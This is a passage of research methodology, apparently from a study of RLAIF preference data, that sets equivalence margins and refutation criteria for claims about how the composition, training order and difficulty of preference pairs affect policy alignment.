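The experimenter should decide in advance how small a difference has to be to count as none. Two points of win rate is a reasonable limit, because a smaller difference would rarely affect a developer's choice of training data. To refute a claim, the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie between −2 and 2 points, and a non-significant result alone is not enough.

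| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Composition predicts alignment | Mostly easy, balanced and mostly hard sets lead to policies within 2 points of each other, with judge labels as well as gold labels |
| Training order predicts alignment | Easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and individually shuffled training lead to policies within 2 points of each other |
| Difficulty adds to accuracy | Adding difficulty does not reduce prediction errors for held-out families, and reward models matched on accuracy lead to policies within 2 points of each other |

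Some results would narrow a claim without refuting it. If composition mattered with judge labels but not with gold labels, it would still predict alignment in ordinary RLAIF, but wrong labels would be the cause and a better judge would remove the effect. If hard pairs helped in some families and hurt in others, developers could use composition to predict results only for families they had already tested. If hard-to-easy training did worse than the other orders, which all did about equally well, order would matter, but developers could avoid the problem by shuffling their pairs.

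The claim that difficulty improves predictions of alignment beyond what accuracy provides is the easiest to confirm by mistake. If difficulty's apparent contribution shrinks as the test set used to measure accuracy grows from 500 to 20,000 pairs, error in measuring accuracy probably explains it. If the contribution remains with the larger test set but disappears when the analysis includes accuracy on close pairs, developers would do better to measure that accuracy than the difficulty of the training data.
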